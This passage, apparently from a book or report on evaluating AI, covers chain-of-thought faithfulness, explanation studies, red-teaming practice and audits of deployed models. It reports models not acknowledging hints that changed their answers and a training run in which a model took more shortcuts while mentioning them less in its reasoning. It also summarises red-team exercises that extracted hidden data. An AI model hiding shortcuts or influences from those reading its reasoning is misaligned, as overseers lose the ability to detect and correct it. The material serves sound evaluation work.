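Language models can generate explanations in plain words, which are much easier to read than a list of contributions. Many also produce a *chain of thought*, a series of reasoning steps, before they answer. Researchers often test whether this reasoning is faithful by adding a hint to a question. If the hint changes the model's answer, they check whether the reasoning mentions it.

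Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, tested whether 12 openly available models acknowledge hints that change their answers, using 498 multiple-choice questions and six kinds of hint. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases. The share of these cases in which a model acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. When the hint played on a model's tendency to agree with people, models acknowledged it 53.9% of the time overall. An earlier test by Chen and colleagues, which Young cites, found lower rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1, both now old.

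Users may learn even less than these figures suggest, because many applications show them only the final answer. Young counted keywords and found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers.

The exact rates depend on what researchers count as an acknowledgement. Three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) also disputes the test, arguing from experiments on three small models that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For example, a hint might lead a model to notice a good argument, which then determines its answer.

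This objection is fair if the purpose is to find out whether the written steps matter. But an auditor looking for discrimination also needs to know about the hint, because a candidate's race could influence a decision in the same way without being mentioned, as happened in Karvonen and Marks's hiring tests.

Other tests of faithfulness also have gaps. Some researchers alter a step in a model's written reasoning and see whether the answer changes. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) warns that this may miss a model that also relies on reasoning it never writes down. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that existing tests of faithfulness are unsuitable for language models' explanations, partly because the models can give different answers and explanations when asked the same question again.

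Training can make a model's written reasoning less informative. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. According to figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent over the run, while signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions increased by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a similar run without this penalty on the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant.

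Someone counting suspicious phrases would have concluded that the model was cheating less, when it was probably cheating more. The run was small and didn't contribute to any released model. But a builder could make a similar mistake by rewarding a model for explanations that sound fair.

Reviewers may also have less reasoning to read from some models. In *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, Constantin (2026) reports that safety researchers say OpenAI's Astra does less of its reasoning in visible text. Written reasoning is still worth checking because reviewers can investigate any shortcut it mentions, though they learn much less from finding no mention of race or shortcuts.

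### Whether people make better decisions

Even a faithful explanation may not help the person who reads it. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability With Humans*, cited in *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (2026), states its main finding in its title. The existing human studies include some large experiments.

One of the most informative experiments is a trial by Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, published in the medical journal JAMA in 2023. Malcom and Smith, in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, describe how 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants used real cases to diagnose patients who had acute respiratory failure. A model rated how likely each patient was to have pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. According to The Hospitalist, the researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians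 to see the ratings with explanations and 231 to see only the ratings. The explanations were heatmaps that highlighted the parts of the chest X-ray behind the model's rating.

Without help, the clinicians' accuracy was about 73%. A reasonably accurate model raised this by 2.9 percentage points on its own and by 4.4 points with heatmaps. The researchers also deliberately trained biased models, including one that rated pneumonia as very likely in anyone aged 80 or over. These models lowered accuracy by 11.3 points.

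The heatmaps did not help the clinicians recover from the drop in accuracy, even though they highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density, that should have exposed the problem. Clinicians who used such a model every day might eventually notice that it kept diagnosing pneumonia in older patients, but patients could receive the wrong treatment in the meantime.

*Overreliance* means accepting wrong advice, and a persuasive explanation can make it worse. *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* calls this the "white box paradox". An experiment can detect overreliance only if some of the advice is wrong. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit from explanations, but the advice in that study was always correct, so a participant who agreed with everything would have got a perfect score.

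Wrong explanations may also affect people's later work. In a 2025 study, Spitzer, Holstein and Morrison found that incorrect explanations harmed people's reasoning and their knowledge of how to do the task, according to a summary by Prolific, a company that recruits research participants.

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined 33 studies in which people had to choose between categories, and found that adding explanations to AI advice helped only slightly on average. People who had AI advice with explanations did better than people with no help by 0.52 standard deviations, but most of this came from the advice. Compared with advice alone, explanations added 0.09 standard deviations, in studies with 7,706 participants. That would move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 54th.

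The effect was even smaller in studies with a low risk of bias, where explanations added 0.05 standard deviations, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero, compared with 0.28 in studies with a high risk. The kind of explanation made no clear difference. Feature contributions, such as those LIME and SHAP produce, added 0.11, similar examples added 0.07, and counterfactual explanations had an effect of −0.02.

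People's opinions of an explanation are a poor guide to its effect on accuracy. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reviews a study in which 118 non-experts preferred counterfactual explanations to LIME and one other method. The counterfactual explanations scored higher for understanding, trust and satisfaction, but Haag found no effect of such explanations on accuracy.

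The same review covers an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with it, and 88.5% when they also saw an explanation. The difference between AI with and without an explanation was about seven correct readings out of 875, which was not statistically significant.

Explanations sometimes help more than these averages suggest. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalyses two earlier experiments. In one, all three types of explanation reliably helped people spot deceptive texts. In the other, explanations barely helped people judge whether a text was positive or negative, because they contained little that added to people's own judgement.

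A lender could use this finding before running any experiment. A chart that highlights a farmer's income is unlikely to help a loan officer who is already looking at it. The officer might learn more from a note that very few applicants in the model's training data had similar farms.

### Where explanations are useful

The case for explanations is stronger in debugging, where a developer can compare hundreds of them without a patient waiting. In 2015, Caruana and colleagues described a model that had learned that asthma lowered the risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern was real, because hospitals sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where the treatment improved their chances. Learning it would have raised the model's accuracy on the same hospitals' records, but a hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home could have killed people. Researchers could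 spot the problem because they could read what an interpretable model had learned.

The heatmaps in the JAMA trial might have been useful in the same way, since a developer who saw bones highlighted in one X-ray after another would have had good reason to investigate. However, *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* cites research in which explanations failed to reveal misleading patterns in the data, as well as researchers who would prefer thorough validation of the model. Developers can use explanations to decide what to test next, but they shouldn't treat a normal-looking explanation as proof that the model works properly.

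Another option is to use an interpretable model, which avoids the need for post-hoc explanations. Lundberg and Lee developed SHAP because complex models are often the most accurate on large datasets. This is a strong argument for using complex models on images and free text, where simple models usually do much worse. It is weaker for *tabular data* (records in rows and columns, such as loan applications). Interpretable models can often match opaque ones on such data, and *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* cites an evaluation titled *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off*.

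A lender can test whether an interpretable scorecard is as accurate as a black-box model by training both and comparing them on the same past loans. If it is, the lender gets an exact explanation without losing accuracy. Amsterdam chose an interpretable model for its welfare checks. Staff could still rely too heavily on such a model, but there is less evidence about this because most of the explanations in Haag's studies were post-hoc.

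Explanations may be most valuable to people who want to appeal, and some laws give them a right to an explanation. It doesn't have to describe the whole model. The Universal Credit claimant whose wages for two months fell into one assessment period needs to see the income figure and the dates behind it. A farmer who learns that a payment recorded as missed counted against her can produce the receipt. Haag's meta-analysis can't show how well explanations help people appeal, because it measures how accurate decision-makers are, not whether appeals succeed.

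### What an assessment should test

An assessor can replace the question "Are explanations provided?" with a test for each person who is supposed to use them. For the lender, the tests could look like this.

| Who uses the explanation | Test | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor or developer | Make a copy of the model with a known bias and ask reviewers to find it from the explanations. | Reviewers approve the biased copy. |
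| Loan officer | Mix wrong recommendations into practice cases and give explanations to half the officers. | Officers with explanations accept as many wrong recommendations as the others, or more. |
| Farmer | Put an error in a practice file and show farmers the refusal letter. | Farmers can't find the error or don't know how to challenge it. |

All three tests involve deliberate errors, because explanations matter most when something has gone wrong. The tests are also more practical than measuring a small average improvement. A lender would need about 1,900 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a gain of 0.09 standard deviations at the usual 5% significance level. A much smaller group should be enough to detect a tendency to accept obviously wrong advice.

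If the model gives its reasons in writing, the assessor should also change a fact that shouldn't matter, such as the applicant's gender, and run each version of the application several times. If the decisions change with gender but the reasons never mention it, the lender can't use those reasons as evidence that it treats women fairly.

After seeing the results, the lender may need to change its procedure instead of improving the chart. If loan officers accept too many wrong recommendations, the lender can ask them to record their own decision before they see the program's. This is a *cognitive forcing function*, a step that makes people think before they accept advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos found in 2021 that such steps can reduce overreliance. If farmers can't find the error in the refusal letter, the lender can send them the records it used and the phone number of someone who can change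 the decision.

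## Stress tests by outside testers

Unlike the tests suggested for the lender, which rely on errors the assessor has planted, a stress test, or red teaming, looks for unknown errors. Developers are less likely to find these because they tend to use the application as they intended. Outside testers have different habits, languages and motives. They often find failures that a benchmark would miss, but their results are easy to misread.

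### How a stress test is organised

Suppose the organisation behind the phone service for bean farmers hires outside testers. The two sides first agree on which version and languages to test, which methods to forbid and when to stop. They then list the harms that worry them. Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, recommend starting from the harm and working backwards to the ways it could happen. For the bean service, a farmer could be poisoned by a wrong pesticide dose, lose a crop, or have her phone number revealed to a stranger. Testers who started from a list of known attacks might spend their time on less serious failures, such as getting the service to swear.

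Who should do the testing depends on the possible harms. The bean service needs an agronomist, a security specialist, and speakers of Swahili and Gikuyu. Some testers should behave like attackers and others like ordinary callers. Bullwinkel and colleagues think a harmful answer is probably worse when an ordinary user gets it by accident than when someone works to produce it, yet most safety research assumes an attacker.

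The testers also need access to a copy of the whole application, so that they don't disrupt the real one. If they see only the final answers, they can show that some advice was wrong, but not whether the speech software, the document search or the language model caused the error. They should record every question and answer, the version of the application, and the number of attempts, because the answers can vary.

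Next, the testers grade each failure by how bad the harm would be and how easily a user could cause it. A wrong drug dose given in reply to a plain question should rank far above a rude joke that took an expert forty attempts to get. The testers report the failures to the builder, who makes fixes, and then they test again. At Microsoft, the red team finds the problems and the product teams fix them, sometimes over several rounds.

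Repairs can cause new failures. A filter that stops the bean service from giving dangerous doses might also stop it from giving safe ones. The retest should therefore include the original failures, variations on them, and ordinary questions that the service used to answer well.

### Singapore's pilot

In February 2025, the AI Verify Foundation launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot to try outside testing on real applications. The foundation is a non-profit subsidiary of Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency. The pilot matched 17 deployers with 16 specialist testing firms, according to the foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*. Each application had to be live or intended to go live. The testers had to examine the whole application, not just the model, and could not belong to the organisation that had built or deployed it.

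Twelve of the applications were for internal users and five for external ones. The testers mostly wrote or generated new test questions for each application. They rarely used ready-made benchmarks, except to check public-facing applications for unsafe content. Deployers were most often interested in the risks of inaccuracy, breaches of industry rules and unsafe content, and unfair treatment was not in the top three.

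AskMax is a chatbot that answers questions about Singapore's Changi Airport, such as how to check in or change planes. AI Verify Foundation's *CAG x Prism Eval x Guardrails* (2025) covers two tests of it. In one, PRISM Eval, a Paris firm, sent it about 27,000 hostile prompts in six categories, including hate and illegal activities. A language model graded the replies from −2 (a complete refusal) to +4 (detailed harmful help). A score of 3 or more counted as a failure.

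Guardrails AI, a San Francisco firm, simulated about 100 realistic conversations on each topic and looked for false statements, toxic language and needless refusals. To find false statements, its software split each reply into separate claims and checked them against the airport's documents. The firm adjusted its automated judges over three or four rounds until they matched the criteria it had discussed with the airport. People then checked a sample of the results from every topic.

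The plan was to test AskMax, improve it and test it again. The testing priorities changed midway, after recurring patterns appeared in the simulated conversations. But the published study doesn't give failure rates or describe the improvements, so readers can't tell how much safer AskMax became. PRISM Eval measured how many steps it took on average to get a harmful reply. The industry has no accepted pass mark for public chatbots, so the airport had to judge the result against its own expectations.

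An anonymous insurer gave testers of a road-safety chatbot much less access. AI Verify Foundation's *Public Road Safety Chatbot* (2025) reports that the firm Verify AI could see only the chatbot's final answers. The firm tested it with 10,000 ordinary questions, 100,000 driving questions that went beyond the chatbot's main document, and 50,000 hostile questions.

Verify AI found that many of the answers counted as errors in the accuracy score were refusals. Refusals usually do less harm than wrong answers and need different repairs, so the insurer could not have worked out what to fix from the accuracy score alone. The chatbot also often made things up, but Verify AI struggled to find out why because it could not see which passages the chatbot had retrieved. The study does not report any repairs.

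The testers spent 38 hours on this test and the insurer spent eight, and fees for commercial language models came to less than £1,000. Changi's test with PRISM Eval took more work. The airport and the testers each spent about 50 hours on it, and the chatbot's developer spent a week.

Software did most of the judging in these tests, so it matters which answers people check. In AI Verify Foundation's *Fourtitude.ai x AIDX* (2025), testers tried to get culturally, racially or religiously offensive replies from a customer-service chatbot. Human experts reviewed only high-risk replies that had scored badly, so they could correct false alarms but would never have seen an insult that the software missed. Checking a sample from every topic, as Guardrails AI did, gives people a chance to catch such mistakes.

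### The starter kit and the Sandbox

IMDA used lessons from the pilot to draft the Starter Kit, a testing guide for other businesses. IMDA's *Singapore Unveils Insights from World's First Technical Testing of Real World Applications* (2025) announced a consultation on the kit in May 2025. The kit explains how to choose which risks to test for and recommends tests for four of them: made-up information, undesirable content, disclosure of private data, and vulnerability to hostile prompts.

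The kit's four risks are a sensible place to start, but they leave out much of what a responsible AI assessment covers. An AI Verify Foundation overview lists unfair treatment and a lack of human oversight or recourse separately, as considerations for particular uses. A lender could test for all four risks without finding out whether its program turned down more women than men.

The pilot's successor, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, opened in July 2025 and is still running. Deployers and testers have three months to complete the testing and write a case study, which the AI Verify Foundation publishes. The foundation's *Real applications. Real testing. Real trust. Real impact* (2026) reports a total of 30 applications by May 2026, which appears to include the pilot's 17. The new ones include an AI agent for hiring, a chatbot that gives junior doctors clinical guidance, and one that offers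 children early emotional support.

Singapore also announced an accreditation programme for AI testers in May 2026. Participants in the pilot had asked for one, along with common standards. According to AI Verify Foundation's *What's next?*, they wanted different testers to reach the same result when examining the same system.

### Experts looking for stereotypes

Commercial testers may not know what counts as an insult in Hanoi or Jakarta. In November 2024, IMDA and the non-profit Humane Intelligence brought 54 experts from nine Asian countries to Singapore to test four language models for stereotypes, in English and in the experts' own languages. The experts came from fields such as linguistics and sociology, and didn't know which model they were using. The models' developers had agreed to the exercise.

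The testers had to write like ordinary users, not attackers. In one example from IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025), a tester asked the model for a conversation between three Singaporean prisoners convicted of gambling, drunkenness and drug use. The model gave the gambler a Chinese name, the drunk an Indian name and the drug user a Malay name. Someone who didn't know Singapore's racial stereotypes could easily have missed the problem.

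When testers thought an answer was biased, they flagged it, and trained annotators decided whether to accept the flag.

| | Answers flagged | Flags accepted | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 829 | 408 | 49.2% |
| Regional languages | 1,380 | 927 | 67.2% |
| Total | 2,209 | 1,335 | 60.4% |

IMDA calls the last column a success rate, but it is the share of flags that the annotators agreed with, not the share of all answers that were biased. IMDA takes the higher figure for regional languages as a sign that safeguards are weaker in them, but warns that the testers' language skills affected the results. IMDA-affiliated staff scored the English answers and an annotator from each country scored the others, so some of the gap may also come from stricter judging in English.

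Under the scoring rules, testers got three points for producing a biased answer with one prompt but only one point if they needed three prompts. This probably helps explain why 86% of the accepted cases took a single prompt.

Annotation was the hardest part of the project. In one disputed case, a model suggested cities in the Indian state of Bihar to a Bihari man looking for a partner, and a tester flagged this as bias. IMDA thought it might be unfair to penalise the answer, because many people look for a partner from a similar culture. Some annotators would have preferred a sliding scale to a choice between "harmful" and "not harmful".

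Bullwinkel and colleagues got a more reassuring result when they tested Microsoft's Phi-3.5 models in English, Chinese, Spanish and Dutch. The models' safety training was only in English, but it carried over surprisingly well to the other three languages. This is compatible with IMDA's finding that models did worse in regional languages, because Mandarin and Hindi were exceptions. Safeguards may hold up better in languages with plenty of training text. A good result in English or Mandarin is therefore weak evidence about how the bean service would respond to a caller who speaks Gikuyu.

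A second Singapore challenge, in January 2026, tested simulated applications instead of models. More than 80 testers from 14 countries tried to extract hidden data from seven applications. IMDA's *Challenge Report* (2026) concludes that applications in regional languages were more vulnerable to most kinds of attack. However, attacks that relied on social conventions or authority worked in 38% of English attempts and 26% of regional-language ones.

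### What one failure proves

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, note that testers often use red teaming as an "existence proof". If a tester gets an application to reveal one customer's address, the application can reveal addresses, even if its average score is good. The builder can start fixing the failure without knowing how common it is.

But the tester chose questions that were likely to cause trouble, so the results don't show how often customers would see the failure. That depends on how often people ask such a question and how often the application then fails. If one caller in 10,000 asks the bean service a certain question, and the answer is dangerous 20% of the time, one caller in 50,000 would get a dangerous answer to it.

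Testers can estimate how often an application fails on a question by repeating it. Microsoft's team sent each prompt to an image generator 50 times and counted the men and women in the pictures. Finding out how often people ask the question requires call logs or a field test. A stress test also may not reveal the worst case. In NIST's ARIA pilot, the TV chatbot looked riskier in field testing than in red teaming.

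Finding no failure proves much less than finding one. In the 2026 challenge, a tester extracted hidden data on the first attempt by asking a simple question in Khmer, but the same question in English took 58 attempts. A tester who stopped after 57 would have reported that the English version was safe.

Using a large number of prompts doesn't solve this. Suppose an application gave safe replies to all 27,000 prompts in a test the size of PRISM Eval's. If the prompts were a random sample of ordinary use, the true failure rate would probably be below one in 9,000. But the prompts would come from one firm's software and cover only the categories the deployer had chosen, so the result would be weak evidence about other harms or about attackers with better methods.

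### Why success rates are hard to compare

Testers often report an *attack success rate*, the share of attacks that produced a harmful result. Small differences in method can change this rate enormously, so using it to choose between two chatbots is usually a mistake.

Suppose two firms test the same farm chatbot with the same 100 questions, and each question has a 2% chance of getting a dangerous answer each time someone asks it. The first firm asks each question once, so it should find about two failures, a rate of 2%. The second asks each question 50 times and counts it as a failure if any answer is dangerous. The chance of at least one dangerous answer is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%, so the second firm should report a failure rate of about 64%.

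Chouldechova and colleagues found a real comparison that gave two attack methods unequal numbers of attempts. A research team reported an 89% success rate for its new method and 31% for an older one. But the new method could pick from 392 answers to each question, while the older method got only one. With 392 attempts, even a 1% chance of success per attempt becomes a 98% chance of at least one success.

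The judge can also distort the comparison. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two equally unsafe systems and a judge that is 80% accurate on both. The table shows how the distortion could arise with 100 answers from each system.

| | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous answers | 50 | 50 |
| Dangerous answers the judge catches | 38 | 45 |
| Safe answers the judge wrongly flags | 8 | 15 |
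| Correct judgements | 80 | 80 |
| Reported success rate | 46% | 60% |

Chatbot B looks much worse only because the judge flags its answers more readily. A buyer who asked for the judge's overall accuracy would not discover this.

The questions may also be poor tests of safety. Chouldechova and colleagues examined one set of supposedly harmful prompts that included a request for tips on using adult dating apps. They thought only one of the set's ten prompts on political activities would clearly break OpenAI's policy if the model complied. A model could therefore get a bad score for giving acceptable answers.

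The success rates from the two Singapore challenges can't be compared either, because IMDA divided successes by flagged answers in 2024 and by attempts in 2026. A success rate is most useful when a builder keeps the questions, number of attempts and judge the same before and after a repair. People should still check some answers, since a repair can change the chatbot's style and cause the judge to misclassify answers.

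### Is red teaming theatre?

Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, reviewed industry exercises and the research literature and found little agreement about what red teaming means. They argue that presenting it as a solution to every risk comes close to "security theater", which reassures people without making them safer. They accept that companies may be using red teaming effectively in private.

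The criticism is fair when a company announces that experts have red-teamed its chatbot but doesn't say what they tested, what they found or what the company fixed. The criticism applies less to a test that leads to a documented repair. One of Microsoft's tests found an outdated video-processing component that could have let an attacker reach internal systems. The product team updated the component and isolated it from the network.

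Stress tests would be harder to run just for show if organisers agreed on the scope in writing and published it, so that outsiders could see what the testers left out. Feffer and colleagues offer a bank of questions to help organisers plan this. A more varied group of testers also helps, as the prisoners' names showed, though IMDA acknowledges that a few experts can't represent a whole country.

Publishing the results matters most because it lets outsiders check whether the company fixed the problems. Companies reasonably worry that details will help attackers, but they can withhold the exact prompts and still publish the number of serious failures, the kind of harm each could cause, and how many remain unfixed.

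Testers who work without an invitation could lose their accounts or face a lawsuit, because many companies' terms of use forbid attempts to get around safeguards. In 2022 the US Justice Department told its prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research under the main federal computer-crime law. But that policy doesn't stop a company from suing or closing an account, and it was written with security flaws in mind rather than biased answers.

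In 2024 Longpre and colleagues proposed a *safe harbour*, in which AI companies would promise not to sue or suspend researchers who test in good faith and follow rules for disclosing what they find. Attackers could claim to be researchers, but conditions such as reporting failures privately first and leaving other people's data alone can reduce this risk.

Singapore's challenges avoided the problem because the developers took part willingly and the testers followed agreed rules, which in 2026 banned attempts to overload the applications. This approach works well for companies that want to be tested. A safe harbour matters more for applications whose owners don't want them tested, but those owners are the least likely to offer one voluntarily.

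### Who pays the testers

Most of the tests described here were first- or second-party. Microsoft's red team, for example, tests its own company's products. According to the AI Verify Foundation, deployers and testers in the Sandbox are introduced and choose their partners through commercial discussions. This may make it harder for a testing firm known for embarrassing its clients to find new ones.

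The foundation's publication rule is a useful check, but the case studies also advertise both companies. This may be why the airport and insurer studies contain much more about methods than about failures. Nothing suggests that the testers hid anything, but readers can't judge how serious the problems were. IMDA also has mixed interests. It describes itself as both an economic developer and a regulator, and one aim of the pilot was to build a market for testing.

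Accreditation can show that a tester is competent, but an accredited tester still depends on clients. A stronger arrangement would have deployers pay into a common fund that assigns the testers. Before anyone knows the results, the contract could also settle what the testers will publish, and it could let the deployer correct factual errors but not remove findings.

For the bean service, a development agency, rather than the builder, could pay the testers. The agency would also want its project to look successful, so it should commit in advance to publishing the number of serious failures, including any that the builder has not fixed by the time farmers start calling.

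## Audits of systems already in use

A stress test shows how an application can fail. Once the application is in use, an audit can also compare records of what it did with what happened to the people concerned. With good records, an auditor can calculate how often the application was wrong, and for whom, at the settings its deployer uses. Auditors often have difficulty getting the records and deciding what counts as an error.

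### How an audit proceeds

Robot Laura, the Brazilian hospital tool, is a useful example because its audit is public. Laura uses patients' vital signs to warn staff when someone is likely to deteriorate. By 2021 it had processed more than 8.6 million visits at 40 hospitals and clinics. Eticas audited Laura, and the Inter-American Development Bank's *Robô Laura* (2021) gives the full results. The company behind Laura took part voluntarily, according to a blog post by the bank.

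The auditors first asked the company for a model card and checked that it could supply enough information for an audit. They then agreed on a plan of analysis with the company, which gave them 2,874 patient records from 2020, all from one hospital in southern Brazil. Each record listed the patient's sex, age and ward, Laura's score, the threshold for an alert, and whether the patient died or went home.

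Next, the auditors chose to compare patients by sex and age. They could not have compared them by race or income because the records included neither, although their report cites research on a health algorithm that disadvantaged black patients. They left out the seven patients under 18 because the group was too small to analyse.

The auditors then compared errors at the threshold the hospital used, which was 0.069 on Laura's scale of 0 to 1. The company sets this threshold with each hospital's medical team, based more on how many alerts the staff can handle than on any sharp rise in danger at that score. A patient who scores 0.068 is in about as much danger as one who scores 0.070, but only the second sets off an alert. The auditors recommended explaining this to the staff.

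The auditors also interviewed the company's technical team and managers. The pandemic limited fieldwork, so much of what the audit reports about nurses comes from an earlier study and the company's informal surveys. The interviews still showed that doctors did not regularly use the screen that displays the alerts, a problem that error rates could not reveal.

### What Robot Laura's numbers show

Laura missed only 23 of the 421 deaths, but more than half of the patients it flagged survived. This trade-off was probably deliberate, because a lower threshold catches more deaths but also raises more false alarms. The largest gap between men and women was among patients aged 18 to 39.

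| Patients aged 18 to 39 | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 143 | 217 |
| Deaths | 20 | 12 |
| Patients flagged | 28 | 28 |
| Flagged patients who died | 19 | 11 |
| Precision | 67.9% | 39.3% |
| Deaths missed | 1 (5.0%) | 1 (8.3%) |
| Survivors flagged | 9 (7.3%) | 17 (8.3%) |

The auditors concluded that Laura underestimates the risk for young women, and recommended warning hospital staff. The evidence for this is weak. Low precision means that more of the flagged women were false alarms, which is closer to overestimating their risk. The gap in missed deaths would support the auditors' conclusion, but it comes from one man and one woman. The auditors did not pool everyone aged 18 to 59. Across that whole group, Laura missed 5 of 64 deaths among women and 3 of 80 among men, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

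Most of the gap in precision arises because 14.0% of the men in this age group died but only 5.5% of the women. If the women had died at the men's rate and Laura had kept the same error rates for women, its precision for them would have been about 64%, close to the men's 67.9%. Recalibrating the model would not remove this part of the gap, but a nurse still needs to know that an alert for a young woman is more often false than one for a young man.

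Judging Laura's alerts by whether patients died is also a problem, because Laura is meant to get patients help before they die. If a nurse responds to an alert and saves the patient, who then goes home, the audit counts the alert as a false alarm. Some of the 420 false alarms in these records may therefore be patients whom Laura helped save, but nobody can tell which.

A hospital can test a model silently, hiding its scores from staff so that its alerts cannot change what happens to patients. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports a silent test that ran for more than five months. Silent testing is easy before launch, but once staff rely on the alerts, hiding them from some patients' nurses is much harder to justify.

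Other deployers never see the outcome for many of the people they assess. An employer does not learn how well rejected applicants would have done the job, and a lender does not learn whether a farmer it turned down would have repaid. New rules may do little to fill this gap. Napolitano (2026) reports in *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means* that the draft EU standard on bias requires tests of a system's data and output but only recommends testing its real-world outcomes.

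### A model that scores 3.9 million children

Eticas also audited the Latin American child-welfare model whose report the commissioning institutions never released. Galdon Clavell and Magaard published the main findings in July 2026 without naming the country. The international institution that had funded the system prompted the audit, and this helped Eticas get broad access to the data.

The model uses 280 variables from seven official sources, including the census, education records and criminal records, in a dataset covering 3.9 million children. Every month it produces priority lists for local childhood offices in pilot areas, with alerts for the 5% of children with the highest scores.

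The model predicts whether a child will enter a protection programme that involves separation from the family, which is narrower than the risk of vulnerability that officials say the score represents. The developers chose this target from five candidates because the model could predict it best. Many children suffer serious violations of their rights without entering such a programme, because it has no room, a judge decides against it or the agency never hears about them. The model therefore finds children who resemble the agency's past cases and is likely to miss the kinds of children the agency has always missed.

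The model's headline score was an area under the ROC curve of 0.94. At the alert threshold, it detected 73% of the children who were later separated and missed about one in four. Galdon Clavell and Magaard warn that a caseworker who hears "94 percent accurate" may wrongly assume that a child without an alert is safe.

They do not report the model's precision, but it can be calculated from the audit's figures. Take 1,000 typical children:

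1. About 3 of them will be separated from their families.
2. The model detects 73% of these, or about 2.2 children.
3. It flags the top 5%, or 50 children.
4. The precision is 2.2/50, or about 4.4%.

About 4 in every 100 alerts would be for a child who is later separated. If offices everywhere used the model, it would flag 195,000 of the 3.9 million children. About 8,500 of those flagged would later be separated, and the model would miss another 3,200 children who would be.

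This is still much better than choosing at random, which would find 0.3 true cases per 100 children. Whether it is good enough depends on what an alert leads to. If a caseworker phones to offer the family help, reaching four children in time may justify 96 unnecessary calls. If an alert starts an investigation, 96 families would go through one needlessly. Some of the 96 children may also need help without ever entering the programme, but records of separations cannot show how many.

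The auditors found large differences in who got a high score:

- The model rated citizens as high-risk at 1.62 times the rate of foreign children. Many migrant children have no national identity number, so official records probably miss a lot of them.
- Indigenous children got higher predicted risks than other children, although the developers had deliberately left indigenous status out of the model.
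- Children with a relative who had been through the protection agency were almost nine times as likely to get a high-risk prediction.
- The model had 40 variables about mothers and only 15 about fathers.
- Scores rose as parents' education and the income of the municipality fell.

These comparisons show whom the model flags, but not whether it is wrong more often about some groups. A relative's history with the agency may be a real sign of danger, but using it may also keep a whole family under suspicion after one contact. For migrant children, better statistics on the same data would not settle the question. If the agency does not know that a child exists, its records contain neither her risk factors nor the harm done to her.

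The developers left out children aged 16 and 17, and children with no information about their parents, when they trained and tested the model, but the model scores these children every month. An auditor can find this kind of mistake by comparing the children included in the data with the children the model scores. Accuracy scores would not reveal it, because the test data left out these children too.

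Eticas recommended telling every user what the model actually predicts and giving caseworkers the detection rate instead of the headline score. It also recommended recording indigenous and migrant status for evaluation only. Outsiders cannot check whether the government did any of this, and Eticas assumes the system is still running. Readers cannot check the audit either, because they don't know the country or the full methods. When the government announced the system, Eticas said publicly that the system would work as a poverty detector, so it already had an opinion before the audit. The finding about the excluded children does not depend on that opinion, but the label "poverty detector" partly does.

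### Hospital algorithms in the United States

The best-known case of a bad proxy target concerns software that American health systems use to choose patients for extra help. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers et al., 2019) found that black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same risk score. The software predicted the cost of a patient's care, and health systems spend less on black patients because they have less access to care. Correcting the disparity would have raised black patients' share of those getting extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

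By some measures, cost looked like a good proxy for health. An auditor who compared predicted costs with actual costs could have found the model accurate for both groups. The researchers found the problem by checking a second outcome, signs of uncontrolled illness. The remedy in such cases is to predict something closer to what the hospital cares about, which it can often do with records it already has.

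The sepsis model sold by Epic, a large American supplier of hospital records software, performed worse than the company claimed. In 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan published an *external validation*, a test on patients whose data the developer had not used. Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic’s widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds* reports that they studied nearly 40,000 hospital stays. The area under the ROC curve was 0.63, compared with 0.76 to 0.83 on Epic's fact sheet. The researchers ignored alerts that came after a doctor or nurse had already acted, since such alerts make a model look accurate without helping anyone.

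One of the researchers says in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis was not wrong, and that the two sides defined the onset of sepsis differently. Epic used billing codes, which the researchers considered imprecise and of little use to doctors.

A sepsis model's measured performance depends heavily on how sepsis is defined and which patients are included. In the silent test by Dutta and colleagues, the same scores for the same 198,494 hospital visits gave an area of 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on which of three standard definitions of sepsis they used. With the definition that gave 0.89 overall, the area fell to 0.75 for patients admitted to the hospital from the emergency department. Most of the other visits were by people who went home without being admitted, and few of them had sepsis, so the model could easily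 rank them correctly. A supplier could therefore report a better result by choosing a favorable definition and set of patients, without stating anything false.

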